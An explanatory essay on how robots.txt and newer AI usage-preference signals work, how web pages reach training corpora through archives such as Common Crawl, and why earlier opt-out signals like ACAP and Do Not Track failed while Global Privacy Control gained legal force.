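# Consent norms for web crawling and their limits as governance of AI training data

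## How web pages become training data, and how robots.txt works

A web crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually by following links. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI developers use them to gather much of the text their models learn from. A website's operator can use robots.txt, a text file at the root of the site, to ask named crawlers to fetch or avoid given paths. Compliance is voluntary. The convention dates from 1994, and since 2023 operators have also used it to refuse AI training. Such a refusal is an opt-out signal, a machine-readable statement that refuses a use unless the refuser later permits it. Its effect depends partly on the rules for reading the file and partly on what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it.

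### From page to model

Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article about a flood at the path /news/flood.html on its site. A crawler finds the address in a link on the front page, adds the address to its list of pages to visit, and later sends the newspaper's server a request like one from a browser. The request includes a user agent, the name the crawler uses to identify itself. The server returns the page.

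The newspaper's server records that exchange in its log. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied such logs from 36 websites at their university. Each entry listed the visitor's user agent, the time, the IP address (which the researchers scrambled for privacy), the path, the server's status code, the number of bytes and the page the visitor came from. The newspaper can therefore see when a visitor identifying itself as a particular crawler fetched the flood article, but the log doesn't record what the visitor did with the article afterwards.

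The crawler's operator stores a copy. That operator is often not the company that trains the model. Kim and colleagues note that developers can crawl the web themselves or reuse a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Some datasets, such as LAION-5B, contain only addresses, so each user has to download the items again. Common Crawl documents its copies well and is a good example of record-keeping at this stage. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists that month's collection, crawled over two weeks, as 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed.

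The archive keeps its raw pages in a format called WARC (Web ARChive). *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) shows the record for one page of a radio station's site. The record contains the page's full address, the time of the fetch to the second, the server's IP address, and a digest, a short fingerprint of the content that lets a later reader detect any change. The server's whole reply follows, including the HTTP headers, which are technical lines sent before the page itself.

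Common Crawl also offers text-only versions of its records, called WET files, which its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes as body text without the HTML code, images or other media. In August 2026 the full records took up about 85 tebibytes compressed and the text files under 6. In Merity's example, the text version keeps the address and date but not the server's headers. If a site places a refusal in those headers, a developer who starts from the text files will not find it in them.

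The newspaper's robots.txt is not stored with the article either. Common Crawl archives the robots.txt files it fetches as a separate set, so anyone who wants to know what the newspaper had asked for on the day of the crawl has to look it up there by site and date, which takes deliberate work.

Developers then filter the raw crawl, discarding much of the duplicate text, spam and navigation menus it contains. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches web crawling GPTBot* in 2023 said the company removes, among other things, sources with paywalls, sources known to gather personally identifiable information, and text that violates its policies. Common Crawl has added quality and category labels from IBM to its own data so that users can filter by them. Developers decide what to record at this stage, so a team may keep the web address of each remaining text and log what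 each filter removed, or it may keep only the text. No shared format is as well established for these records as WARC is for crawls.

What survives enters the training corpus, the collection of text, images or other data from which a model learns. There, the flood article is mixed with material from many other sources, such as books, computer code and licensed archives. A well-kept corpus records the source and crawl date of each document, but a badly kept one may record only the bulk collection from which a batch came, such as "Common Crawl, August", without identifying the newspaper.

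Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determines its output, as the model processes text. Afterwards, the article exists in the model only as its effect on those numbers, mixed with the effects of all the other text, so the model has no entry for the newspaper that anyone could look up or delete. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, therefore tells site operators that a block affects only future training and does not remove what a model has already learned.

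*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Under one passage in the draft, anyone who distributes a model would pass on the preferences attached to its training data along with the model, or at least indicate which uses are consistent with those preferences. The working group has not decided whether to keep the passage.

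### How a crawler reads the file

The rules for robots.txt itself are more settled. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, the IETF's standard for the format, define a file made of groups. A group opens with one or more user-agent lines, which name the crawlers it addresses, and continues with Allow and Disallow lines, each followed by a path. An asterisk in place of a name makes a wildcard group. The newspaper's file might look like this:

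```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/obituaries/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /news/
```

Suppose a site's robots.txt file has a group of rules for GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, and a wildcard group, but no group for Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Each crawler first checks for a group with its own name, so GPTBot uses its named group and CCBot falls back on the wildcard group. The crawler then compares the path of the page it is about to request with the paths in that group's rules, starting from the first character, and applies the rule with the longest matching path.

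| Path | CCBot | GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| /news/flood.html | May fetch: no rule in the wildcard group matches | Should not fetch: /news/ matches |
| /archive/1987/fire.html | Should not fetch: /archive/ matches | May fetch: no rule in its own group matches |
| /archive/obituaries/lee.html | May fetch: the Allow path has 20 characters, the Disallow path 9 | May fetch: no rule in its own group matches |

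People often misread the middle row. A group that names a crawler replaces the wildcard group for that crawler rather than adding to it, so the newspaper's editor has let GPTBot into the archive by giving it a separate rule that blocks the news pages. The editor may well have meant to close the archive to every crawler and the news pages to GPTBot as well. Repeating the archive rules under GPTBot's name would do that.

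The top row shows a different problem. GPTBot doesn't fetch the flood article, but CCBot is allowed to fetch it and puts it in a public archive, where any developer can get it without visiting the newspaper's site. VentureBeat raised the same doubt in 2023, when OpenAI first explained how to block GPTBot, saying that others scrape the web so widely that blocking one crawler may not keep a page out of training data.

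Under the standard, the order of the rules makes no difference. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equivalent, Allow wins, and crawlers may fetch any page that no rule matches. Crawlers ignore case when matching their own names but should respect it in paths, so a rule for /News/ does not cover /news/flood.html. If two groups of rules name the same crawler, they count as one group. In a path, an asterisk stands for any run of characters and a dollar sign marks the end, so an operator can write one rule for every address that ends in .gif. The file covers only the host that serves it, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells operators to repeat their rules on every subdomain they want to block crawlers from.

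Koster and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a crawler fails to get the file. If the server replies with a code between 400 and 499, such as 404 for "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server breaks down (codes 500 to 599) or the network fails, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. If the failure goes on for a long time (the standard gives 30 days as an example), the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. The rules presumably differ because a 404 suggests that the operator has written no rules, while a crash doesn't show whether any exist. Oddly, the 400s also include 403, "forbidden", so a site that uses this code to refuse a crawler's request for robots.txt has, under the standard, put no restriction on that crawler. Anthropic similarly warns operators that blocking its IP addresses may not guarantee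 an opt-out, because its crawlers then cannot read the file.

A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt but should not use that copy for more than 24 hours unless the file has become unreachable. A rule that the newspaper adds at noon on Monday may therefore have no effect on even a compliant crawler until noon on Tuesday.

Robots.txt only restrains crawlers that are programmed to follow it. Koster and colleagues state in their introduction that the rules "are not a form of access authorization." The server does not check requests against the file, so a crawler that never opens it still gets the page. Operators who want to keep a page private need access control, such as a password. Koster and colleagues add that listing a sensitive path in robots.txt advertises it, since anyone can read the file. Crawler names are not secure either, because each crawler declares its own. In slides for an IETF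 meeting, Google remarked that a person with an ordinary Chrome browser can change its user agent to anything in less than a minute.

### Fetching a page and using it

Allow and Disallow rules specify whether a crawler may fetch a page, but they can't specify what others may do with the page afterwards. A statement about that later use is called a usage preference. For example, a newspaper might want its flood article in a search engine but not in a training corpus.

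*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a companion to Keller and Thomson's draft, proposes adding such statements to robots.txt. In this "two-stage arrangement", Allow and Disallow would still determine which pages a crawler may acquire, and a new Content-Usage line would set the terms of use for those pages. For example, "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" refuses training but still allows crawling. A site could also send the same line in the HTTP headers of a single page.

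Their design has two consequences for the newspaper. First, a path that crawlers may not fetch carries no usage preference, so if a Disallow line covered the flood article and a developer obtained it elsewhere, the newspaper's file would contain no statement about training on it. Second, the terms that apply to a copy are those in the robots.txt that was current when the crawler fetched the page. A new refusal takes effect only after the crawler has read the new file and fetched the page again. Older copies keep their original terms, so the date in a stored record is important for determining which terms apply.

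The large developers have handled the difference between fetching a page and using it by giving separate names to separate purposes, mainly collecting training data, building a search index, and answering a request that a user has just made.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Google-Extended, a name without a crawler |
| Search indexing | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Googlebot |
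| Answering a user's request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Various user-triggered fetchers |

An operator can thus admit OAI-SearchBot and refuse GPTBot, but the separation is less clean than the table suggests. OpenAI states that if a site admits both, it may use the results of a single crawl for search and training, so the newspaper cannot tell from the crawler's name in its log what the visit was for. Google explains that Google-Extended sends no requests of its own. Google's existing crawlers fetch the page, and the Google-Extended setting in robots.txt only controls what the company does with it later. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*, the setting covers the training of future Gemini models and grounding in Gemini Apps and in Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. (Grounding means retrieving pages at the time of a question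 so that a model can base its answer on them.) It does not affect whether a site appears in Google Search. Because the setting does not control fetching, the newspaper cannot tell from its log whether it worked.

The developers disagree most about the bottom row. A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page because a person asked an AI assistant something, not to build a collection. Google says that its own "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch, and OpenAI says for the same reason that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. This amounts to treating the assistant as a kind of browser, and browsers have never consulted robots.txt. The argument is fair when someone pastes in an address and asks for that page, but weaker when the assistant picks the pages itself. Anthropic honours robots.txt for Claude-User along with its other two crawlers, so the exemption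 is a policy choice rather than a technical necessity. Site operators who want to stop the other companies' fetchers have to refuse the requests at the server, as Fox advises.

She also treats AI search features such as Google's AI Overviews as a separate case, because they compose answers from pages already in the search index. They don't fetch the page when they answer, so the site's operator has to rely on settings and on tags inside the page. For training, operators may get a simpler control, a single robots.txt line that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all backed in October 2026.

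### Consent, preference and silence

Suppose the newspaper's file has no rule against GPTBot, and OpenAI trains on the flood article. The newspaper consented, in the ordinary sense, only if someone with the right to decide agreed to that particular use, as when a publisher signs a licence. Some crawling does have this kind of consent. Google's AdsBot ignores the wildcard group with the permission of the publishers whose pages it visits. Keller and Thomson also expect that a contract permitting a use will normally override a machine-readable rule against it.

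A stated preference does not bind anyone by itself. Keller and Thomson say that recipients can choose whether to follow one, and they leave to others the question of when the law might remove that choice. Ignoring a preference can also be rude even when it is lawful. For that reason, the digital-rights group EFF, which believes that scraping for AI training is lawful, welcomed the idea of a tool for signalling objections in 2023.

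A line in robots.txt shows, at most, what the server's operator wants. The freelance photographer whose picture illustrates the flood article probably cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt file, and has no control over the files on sites that copied the picture. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears. The company has an interest in the matter, but the point is correct. Neither an Allow line nor a Disallow line shows whether the photographer consents.

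If a site's operator has never thought about crawlers and has stated no preference, RFC 9309 allows crawlers to fetch its pages. Keller and Thomson's draft, which covers how content is used after it is fetched, treats the site's preference as "unknown" and takes no position on what a developer should assume. A developer who trains on everything not expressly refused is therefore choosing a default that neither document provides. The documents also handle contradictions differently. RFC 9309 permits fetching when Allow and Disallow rules are equivalent, whereas the draft treats conflicting statements about use as a refusal.

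### Provenance, auditability and accountability

Whether an opt-out signal governs training, as opposed to merely expressing a wish about it, comes down to three tests.

Provenance is a record of where each part of a training corpus came from, when, and on what terms. For the flood article, that means the address the developer's copy came from, the day it was collected, and what the newspaper's robots.txt contained that day. A WARC record covers the address and the day. Recording the terms also requires the archived robots.txt, and all of this information has to be kept through filtering.

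Auditability concerns whether someone outside the developer can check a claim about training data. For example, the newspaper should be able to find out whether the flood article was in the corpus without taking the developer's word for it. A developer with complete private records would pass the test of provenance but could still fail this one. Common Crawl allows a partial check. According to Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of the archive, Common Crawl's public index has one row for every crawled page, so the newspaper can search for its article there. A match would show that the article was available to developers, but not which of them used it.

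Accountability means that an identifiable party faces a consequence when it ignores a stated refusal. RFC 9309 contains no penalty, so if GPTBot took the flood article in spite of the Disallow line, any consequence would have to come from a court, a regulator, a contract, or customers who object. If the crawler had used another crawler's name, the newspaper would first have to work out who was responsible.

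## 1993–2022: robots.txt becomes a norm, and other signals fail or gain legal force

Search engines followed robots.txt for nearly three decades although the convention carried no penalty for ignoring it. One explanation is that crawlers and websites both benefited, so neither had to be forced. Another is that such signals last only when the law backs them, which would make robots.txt an exception. Three later signals, two of which failed, allow a rough test of both explanations.

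### Overloaded servers and a mailing list

Martijn Koster worked at Nexor, a British software company, and ran a web server that crawlers, then called robots, spiders or wanderers, visited regularly. *ALIWEB* (Koster, 1994) reports a local test in which a single spider sent a lightly loaded server about three requests per second. That rate mattered because servers were weak. *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995) reports that when Koster simulated twenty simultaneous retrievals on his own machine, it became very slow within minutes.

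Load was only one of the problems robots caused. In *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994), the text of the convention, Koster described robots that fetched the same files repeatedly and others that wandered into temporary files, endlessly nested directories or scripts with side effects, such as voting pages where a robot would cast votes by following every link.

In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) first appealed to manners, asking authors to name their robots, give an email address, announce a run beforehand and stay logged in while it lasted. He wrote that fetching one document per minute was a lot better than one per second, and that one every five minutes was better still. Because a robot used other people's resources, he thought its author should do something in return, such as publishing the results. His examples of bad behaviour included a robot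 that fetched the same hundred or so documents three times in four days.

The guidelines already mention a proposal for keeping robots off servers. Koster presented it to www-talk, a mailing list for people developing the Web, on 25 February 1994. In *Important*, Koster (1994) asked readers not to restart the argument over whether robots were good or bad. He said that the proposal needed no changes to servers, browsers or protocols, and that the major robot writers favoured it.

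In the ALIWEB paper, Koster complained that the Web had no committee or working group for settling such matters. A mailing list for robot authors, maintainers and administrators filled that role, although its charter, in The Web Robots Pages' *WWW Robots Mailing List*, stated that decisions there were not official standards. On 30 June 1994 the list reached a consensus between most robot authors and other interested people. Koster wrote in the resulting text that the standard was "not enforced by anybody". Three days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already used the standard or had authors who had promised to adopt it soon.

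The people who agreed to robots.txt were largely the people who had to follow it. They were solving a traffic problem, and the text of the standard contains nothing about copyright or what a crawler's owner may do with the pages it collects.

Koster's guidelines and his February 1994 message describe a general nuisance rather than a single crash. In a more dramatic popular version, told in jmason.ie's *Obituary* (2025), a mock death notice for robots.txt, the convention dates from 1 February 1994, after a faulty crawler named Websnarf crashed Koster's server. Koster did recount a crash in his 1995 paper, but it happened that year, when the convention was already in place: a robot made 170 requests in a row, and a server that had run fine for weeks went down.

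### Why the crawlers complied

To obey the file, a robot only had to make one extra request per server and read a short text in a simple format. Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, linked the rapid uptake to that simplicity. The file also helped robots, because site operators could use it to mark "black holes", scripts that generate endless links, where a robot would otherwise get stuck.

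There were few robot authors to persuade, and they knew of one another. When someone asked in June 1995 whether anybody tracked all the robots on the Web, Koster (1995) answered that he did, but knew of at least two missing from his list. He published the list on The Web Robots Pages, with a separate section for robots whose details he had not managed to get.

Robot operators criticized careless peers publicly. In October 1994 Nick Arnett warned the www-talk mailing list that his spider would hit servers "fairly hard". Fielding (1994), an engineer who worked on the Web's core protocols, replied that this was "just plain irresponsible", and Connolly (1994), in *No Nasty Robots!*, warned against disregarding the robot guidelines. By April 1995 Koster described "considerable public pressure" on robots to comply. But some robots did not fetch robots.txt at all, as New (1995) reminded www-talk.

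As search became a business, an exchange between sites and search engines developed around robots.txt. Pierce (2024), in *The text file that runs the internet*, a history for The Verge, calls robots.txt a handshake deal among the Web's pioneers. Nielsen (2024) quotes Pierce's description of the terms: a site let a search engine copy its pages, and the engine promised to send people back. A site that shut out a search engine lost visitors, while an engine that ignored robots.txt risked being blocked at the server. In December 2007, Google, Yahoo and other top search companies were still following robots.txt voluntarily, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Publishers Seek Change in Search Result Content* (2007).

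The trade probably better explains why compliance lasted than why it began. Koster's documents from the 1990s are mostly about server load, courtesy and pages not worth indexing. The closest thing to a bargain in them is his request that robot authors publish their results.

In 1995 Koster suggested that the community might accept a robot that shared its data with it, but not one that worked for a single user. That would count against today's user-triggered fetchers. But in *FAQ again* (Koster, 1996), he excluded ordinary browsers from the definition of a robot, because a human operates them and they don't automatically retrieve the documents a page links to.

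### Twenty-eight years without a formal standard

In his 1996 evaluation, Koster called administrative access "the most painful operational problem" because only someone who controlled the whole server could edit robots.txt, and people with pages on large shared machines usually could not. He also noticed that operators used the same Disallow line to mean either that a robot should not fetch a page or that it should not index it, an early form of the gap between fetching and use. He suggested addressing both problems by putting instructions inside the pages themselves, and he wanted any future version to become an RFC or a standard backed by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

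In January 1996 Koster explained that ideas for extending the standard had not become a coherent proposal, partly because there was "little pressure". That December he submitted a draft to the IETF, *A Method for Web Robots Control* (Koster, 1996), which was due to expire on 4 June 1997 and did not become a standard.

Google, the company with the largest stake in crawling, made the next serious attempt at a standard 22 years later. In *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), it acknowledged that developers had interpreted the protocol somewhat differently because it had never become an official standard. The same month, Koster and three co-authors from Google, including Illyes, submitted a new draft, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2019). The IETF published the final version in September 2022 as RFC 9309, a Proposed Standard. The instructions inside pages still remained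 informal. In *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Illyes dates them to 1996 and the first draft to standardise them to 2024.

Since the major search engines had been complying for years before RFC 9309, formal status cannot explain why they did.

### The Internet Archive's refusal

The Internet Archive is a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages for the public to read. In April 2017, it announced in *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (2017) that it intended to rely less on robots.txt.

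It gave two main reasons. First, operators write robots.txt with search engines in mind, so they exclude things like duplicate pages and large files, which an archive needs for a complete snapshot. Second, when a business closes, a new owner may "park" the domain name and block crawlers from it. The Archive had been applying the current robots.txt to its old copies, so the new owner's block hid the entire history of the previous site. The Archive received complaints about such disappearances almost daily. A few months earlier, it had stopped consulting robots.txt on US government and military sites, without problems, and it now planned to do so more broadly. Site owners could still ask by email to have pages removed or their sites left alone.

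Several readers objected to the second reason in the comments. They pointed out that parked domains did damage only because the Archive applied a site's current robots.txt to copies it had made earlier. It could have followed the rules each site had on the day of the crawl, which is how Illyes and Thomson's 2026 draft would treat usage preferences. I think this objection defeats the argument from parked domains, but it doesn't affect the argument about complete snapshots.

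Other critics cared more about who should decide whether a site is archived. One commenter asked how he could now keep a site ephemeral, as he intended. bit-tech's *Internet Archive announces broader crawler scope* reported that the change was controversial because it took control away from webmasters. An archivist writing on the blog inkdroid (2017) accepted a tougher standard for governments but wanted the Archive to keep "the idea of a contract" with less powerful publishers, since the Archive might one day sell its collection to a private company. Archive-It, the Archive's service for institutions that build their own collections, obeys robots.txt unless a user adds a rule to ignore it, according to its help pages.

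The Archive announced what it was doing, defended it and offered another way to refuse, so it is a poor comparison for a crawler that quietly ignores robots.txt. But opting out by email made more work for site owners. They can address every crawler with one robots.txt file, but they have to email each organisation separately, and can only email those they know about.

### ACAP: publishers ask for more

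Publishers wanted finer control over search engines than robots.txt gave them, so they launched the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP) in New York on 29 November 2007, after a year-long pilot. eWeek's *Publishers Dangle New Content Controls for Search* names the Associated Press, Reuters and the Association of American Publishers among ACAP's supporters, and dozens of organisations joined.

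ACAP extended robots.txt so that publishers could state machine-readable terms of use. Search Engine Roundtable's *Will Webmasters Adopt The New Robots.txt Proposal (Automated Content Access Protocol)?* (2007) mentions explicit permissions and time limits among the additions. For example, a newspaper might have let a search engine list an article for a limited period.

No major search engine ever adopted ACAP. In March 2008 a Google spokesman, Rob Jonas, told a media conference that robots.txt provided everything most publishers needed. ACAP replied that "publishers know what they need, and they need ACAP" (Bizcommunity, *ACAP responds to Google*, 2008). A week later the World Association of Newspapers welcomed a statement by Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that supported ACAP's aim but did not commit Google to the protocol. Poynter (2008) guessed that its readers would find this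 confusing. According to Seybold Report's *Google Claims Technical Difficulties Hinder ACAP Adoption* (2008), Microsoft and Yahoo also refused ACAP and stayed with robots.txt.

Search Engine Watch had predicted during planning that the pilot would fail unless some major search engines cooperated. It also noted that existing tools could already do much of what the publishers described, except for access under a licence. The engines already had the pages, so ACAP offered them little besides new obligations. Any publisher could have threatened to block Google with two lines of robots.txt, but would have lost its search visitors by doing so. Other site operators had no reason to write ACAP rules that no search engine would read.

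### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a signal from users instead of websites. Users who switched on the setting asked sites and their advertising partners not to track them, through a "DNT: 1" header that the browser added to every request. Privacy researchers proposed the header in 2009. The US Federal Trade Commission backed the general idea in 2010, and over the next two years Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome added the setting.

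The signal was easy to send, but privacy advocates and advertisers could not agree on what it meant. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people across sites, while advertisers preferred to promise only to stop using such data to target ads. A W3C working group began working on the question in 2011, and in February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, told the White House that its members would honour a browser signal.

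Then Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn the setting on by default. The alliance responded that its members need not honour a choice the user had not made. Fielding, who had scolded the spider's operator in 1994, was by now an editor of the W3C specification. He wrote a patch that made Apache, a widely used web server, disregard the header when it came from that browser. His objection was partly reasonable, because a default reveals little about what a particular user wants, but it also gave companies a convenient reason to ignore the header from all users, including those who had chosen to send it.

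Yahoo stopped honouring Do Not Track in 2014. W3C closed the working group in January 2019, citing insufficient deployment, and Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year. The only legal duty came from a 2013 California law that required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, and a site could comply by disclosing that it did nothing. Honouring the signal meant giving up advertising revenue, and companies could ignore it without losing visitors.

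### Global Privacy Control

Browser makers, publishers and privacy groups launched Global Privacy Control in October 2020. Like Do Not Track, it is a single line ("Sec-GPC: 1") that the browser adds to each request, but its meaning is narrower. According to Mondaq, it lets users send a "Do Not Sell or Share" preference, and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines both selling and sharing. Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox built the signal in, while Chrome users at first needed an extension.

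The companies receiving the signal had no more commercial reason to cooperate than before, but this time California's rules required businesses covered by the Act to treat such a signal as a valid opt-out. The state's attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) enforce this requirement.

The attorney general's first case, in 2022, was against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Cooley (2026) lists honouring Global Privacy Control among the priorities behind a later settlement with Disney. WilmerHale reports that the complaint against Disney alleged the company failed to properly treat the signals as valid opt-outs.

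CalPrivacy has been more active recently. In *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), it alleges that Hertz failed to process the signals, failed to tell consumers how it handled them and made opting out needlessly hard. The case against Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, shows how investigators find such failures. De La Torre (2026) reports in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* that some of the company's trackers were set up in a way that ignored the signal. In one test, agency staff clicked "Decline All" and found that the click itself sent personal information to Meta. Because one tracker could pass data to others, the agency counted at least five violations for each affected visit. Polaris neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. Minnesota's attorney general, who had investigated jointly with CalPrivacy, took the state's first action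 under its consumer privacy law.

| Company | Date | Sum | Main opt-out issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Ignored Global Privacy Control |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Opt-outs that did not stop data reaching advertisers |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Ineffective opt-outs, including by signal |
| Disney | Early 2026 | $2.75 million | Signals and other opt-outs only partly applied |
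| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.1 million | Cookie banners and opt-out tools |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Trackers that ignored the signal |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Signals not processed |

Venable's *As Olympic Buzz Cools, CalPrivacy’s Settlement with PlayOn Sports* (2026) places the PlayOn case in a series of actions over cookie banners and opt-out tools, so the case belongs to the same campaign even though the signal was not its main subject. On the day it announced the Hertz decision, CalPrivacy also fined the clothing company Filson $217,987. It had reduced the fine because Filson could not pay millions.

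These amounts are small for a company like Disney or Hertz, and the orders that come with them may matter more. Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices, and Filson had to stop all device-based sales of Californians' data to advertising companies until it could certify that it complied.

Even so, the law has not made every business comply. In September 2025, three years after the Sephora case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a sweep with other states. IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date* quotes him as saying they had found businesses refusing to honour requests to stop selling personal data. California is still tightening the rules. From January 2027, browsers operating in the state must offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed regulations that would recognise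 Global Privacy Control by name and require businesses to honour a signal before deploying trackers that sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

### Law and mutual interest against the cases

| Signal and recipient | Did the recipient gain by complying? | Legal duty to comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, search engines | Yes | None in the convention | Held |
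| robots.txt, Internet Archive | Little | None in the convention | Openly set aside |
| ACAP, search engines | No | No | Failed |
| Do Not Track, advertisers and websites | No | Disclosure only | Failed |
| Global Privacy Control, businesses under California law | No | Yes | Holds unevenly |

The best evidence that search engines followed robots.txt out of mutual interest comes from comparing it with ACAP. Both were voluntary signals from publishers, but in 2008 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo followed robots.txt and refused ACAP. General goodwill or fear of courts cannot account for the difference. Robots.txt protected a trade that suited the search engines, while ACAP would have changed its terms in the publishers' favour. Technical difficulties, which Google cited, may also have played a part, but a company that expected to gain from the protocol would have had a reason to solve them.

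Comparing Do Not Track with Global Privacy Control helps show how legal force affects compliance. The two headers are nearly identical, and similar companies would lose similar revenue by honoring either one. California required companies to honor Global Privacy Control, but not Do Not Track, and began penalizing companies that didn't. The comparison is imperfect because Global Privacy Control also has a more definite meaning, but that clarity came largely from the statute, which settled what the W3C group had failed to agree on.

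Avoiding lawsuits is a plausible reason for large search companies to have obeyed robots.txt in the 2000s, but it poorly explains what happened in 1994, when robot developers adopted the file within months and argued on their mailing lists about bandwidth and manners. They complied partly because of peer pressure, which depended on a community small enough for one man to keep a list of its members.

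A signal can therefore last if recipients gain from honoring it or have an enforceable duty to do so, though the duty works only if someone can detect a breach. CalPrivacy's investigators could detect one from outside the company by opening a website and watching where the browser sent data. A site operator in the 1990s could read the server log to see which robot had ignored robots.txt. Neither method shows whether a developer has trained a model on a page it already holds.

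## 2007–2023: Training sets built from pages opened to crawlers for other purposes

When websites began refusing AI training in 2023, developers could already draw on copies of their pages going back fifteen years. Many of those copies came from Common Crawl, which Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, the year he left Google. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) links the project to Elbaz's worry that Google's store of data could let it monopolise innovation. Common Crawl set out to give researchers and small companies the kind of data that only large search companies had. Its users were mostly researchers for most of its history, so a site operator who allowed its crawler, CCBot, in 2012 was probably not thinking about language models.

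### How Common Crawl chooses and publishes pages

CCBot works from a database that held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. Common Crawl ranks each domain by harmonic centrality, a score that rises as fewer links separate the domain from the rest of the web, and takes more pages from domains with higher scores. It also favours addresses that CCBot has never fetched or has not fetched recently. Baack reports that about half of each crawl still consists of addresses from earlier crawls, and that no crawl contains a complete copy of a site. A newspaper article may therefore appear in several crawls, with a different date each time, while another article from the same newspaper appears in none.

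Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, including the Crawl-delay directive, which is used to slow a crawler down and is not part of RFC 9309. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells operators that a rule against CCBot will make it "stop crawling your website", but makes no promise about copies already in the archive.

Common Crawl began publishing the robots.txt files it fetches with its August 2016 crawl. In *Data Sets Containing Robots.txt Files and Non-200 Responses*, Nagel (2016) explained that he kept them separate from the pages because they are of no use for analysing natural language. He suggested that developers might test their robots.txt software on them, and did not mention consent. In August 2026 the files took up 0.14 tebibytes compressed, less than 0.2% of the size of the page records, so storage costs can hardly be the reason that developers take the pages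 without them.

Common Crawl also supplies the pages without the sites' permission. Its terms of use require users to indemnify it against claims that arise from training AI on crawled pages, according to *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter from the News Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers. The alliance argues that this clause invites such training while tacitly acknowledging that it is unlawful. The clause is weak evidence of an admission, since a cautious lawyer might write the same one for a lawful service. But it shifts the legal risk to the developer, whom a newspaper cannot identify from its server log.

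### C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma and LAION

Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true number may be higher, since some developers disclosed too little to tell. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the collection. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, gives a figure of 60%, from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. Both figures are right. The 60% is Common Crawl's share of the text the model saw during training, which was lower because OpenAI showed the model its smaller sources more often than their size warranted.

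Most developers in Baack's sample reused a filtered version of the crawl that someone else had published instead of filtering it themselves. The best-known datasets derived from the crawl keep some information about where each item came from.

| Set | Starting material | Information kept with each item |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (Google, 2019) | Text files of the April 2019 crawl | Address and time of crawl |
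| RefinedWeb (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023) | Full page records from many crawls | Address, time and name of the crawl |
| Dolma (Allen Institute for AI, 2023) | Many crawls, C4, code, scientific papers, books and other sources | Source, dates and free-form metadata |
| LAION-400M and LAION-5B (LAION, 2021 and 2022) | Image links in Common Crawl's metadata | Image address, caption, dimensions and a score for how well caption and image match |

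None of the four has a field for the site's robots.txt or its terms of use. LAION-400M comes closest to recording permission, with a column for a Creative Commons licence that contains a question mark wherever LAION's software found none.

C4's filters go further and delete some statements of terms. To clean the text of standard notices, Google's researchers discarded every line containing a phrase such as "terms of use" or "privacy policy". This rule would also delete a sentence like "Our terms of use forbid copying by machines" while keeping the article above it.

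Even when filters leave a notice in place, the material that contains it can still be collected. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman et al., 2026) cites a finding that CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions, contains hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices. That figure is not a count of opt-outs, because a copyright notice is not in itself a refusal of training.

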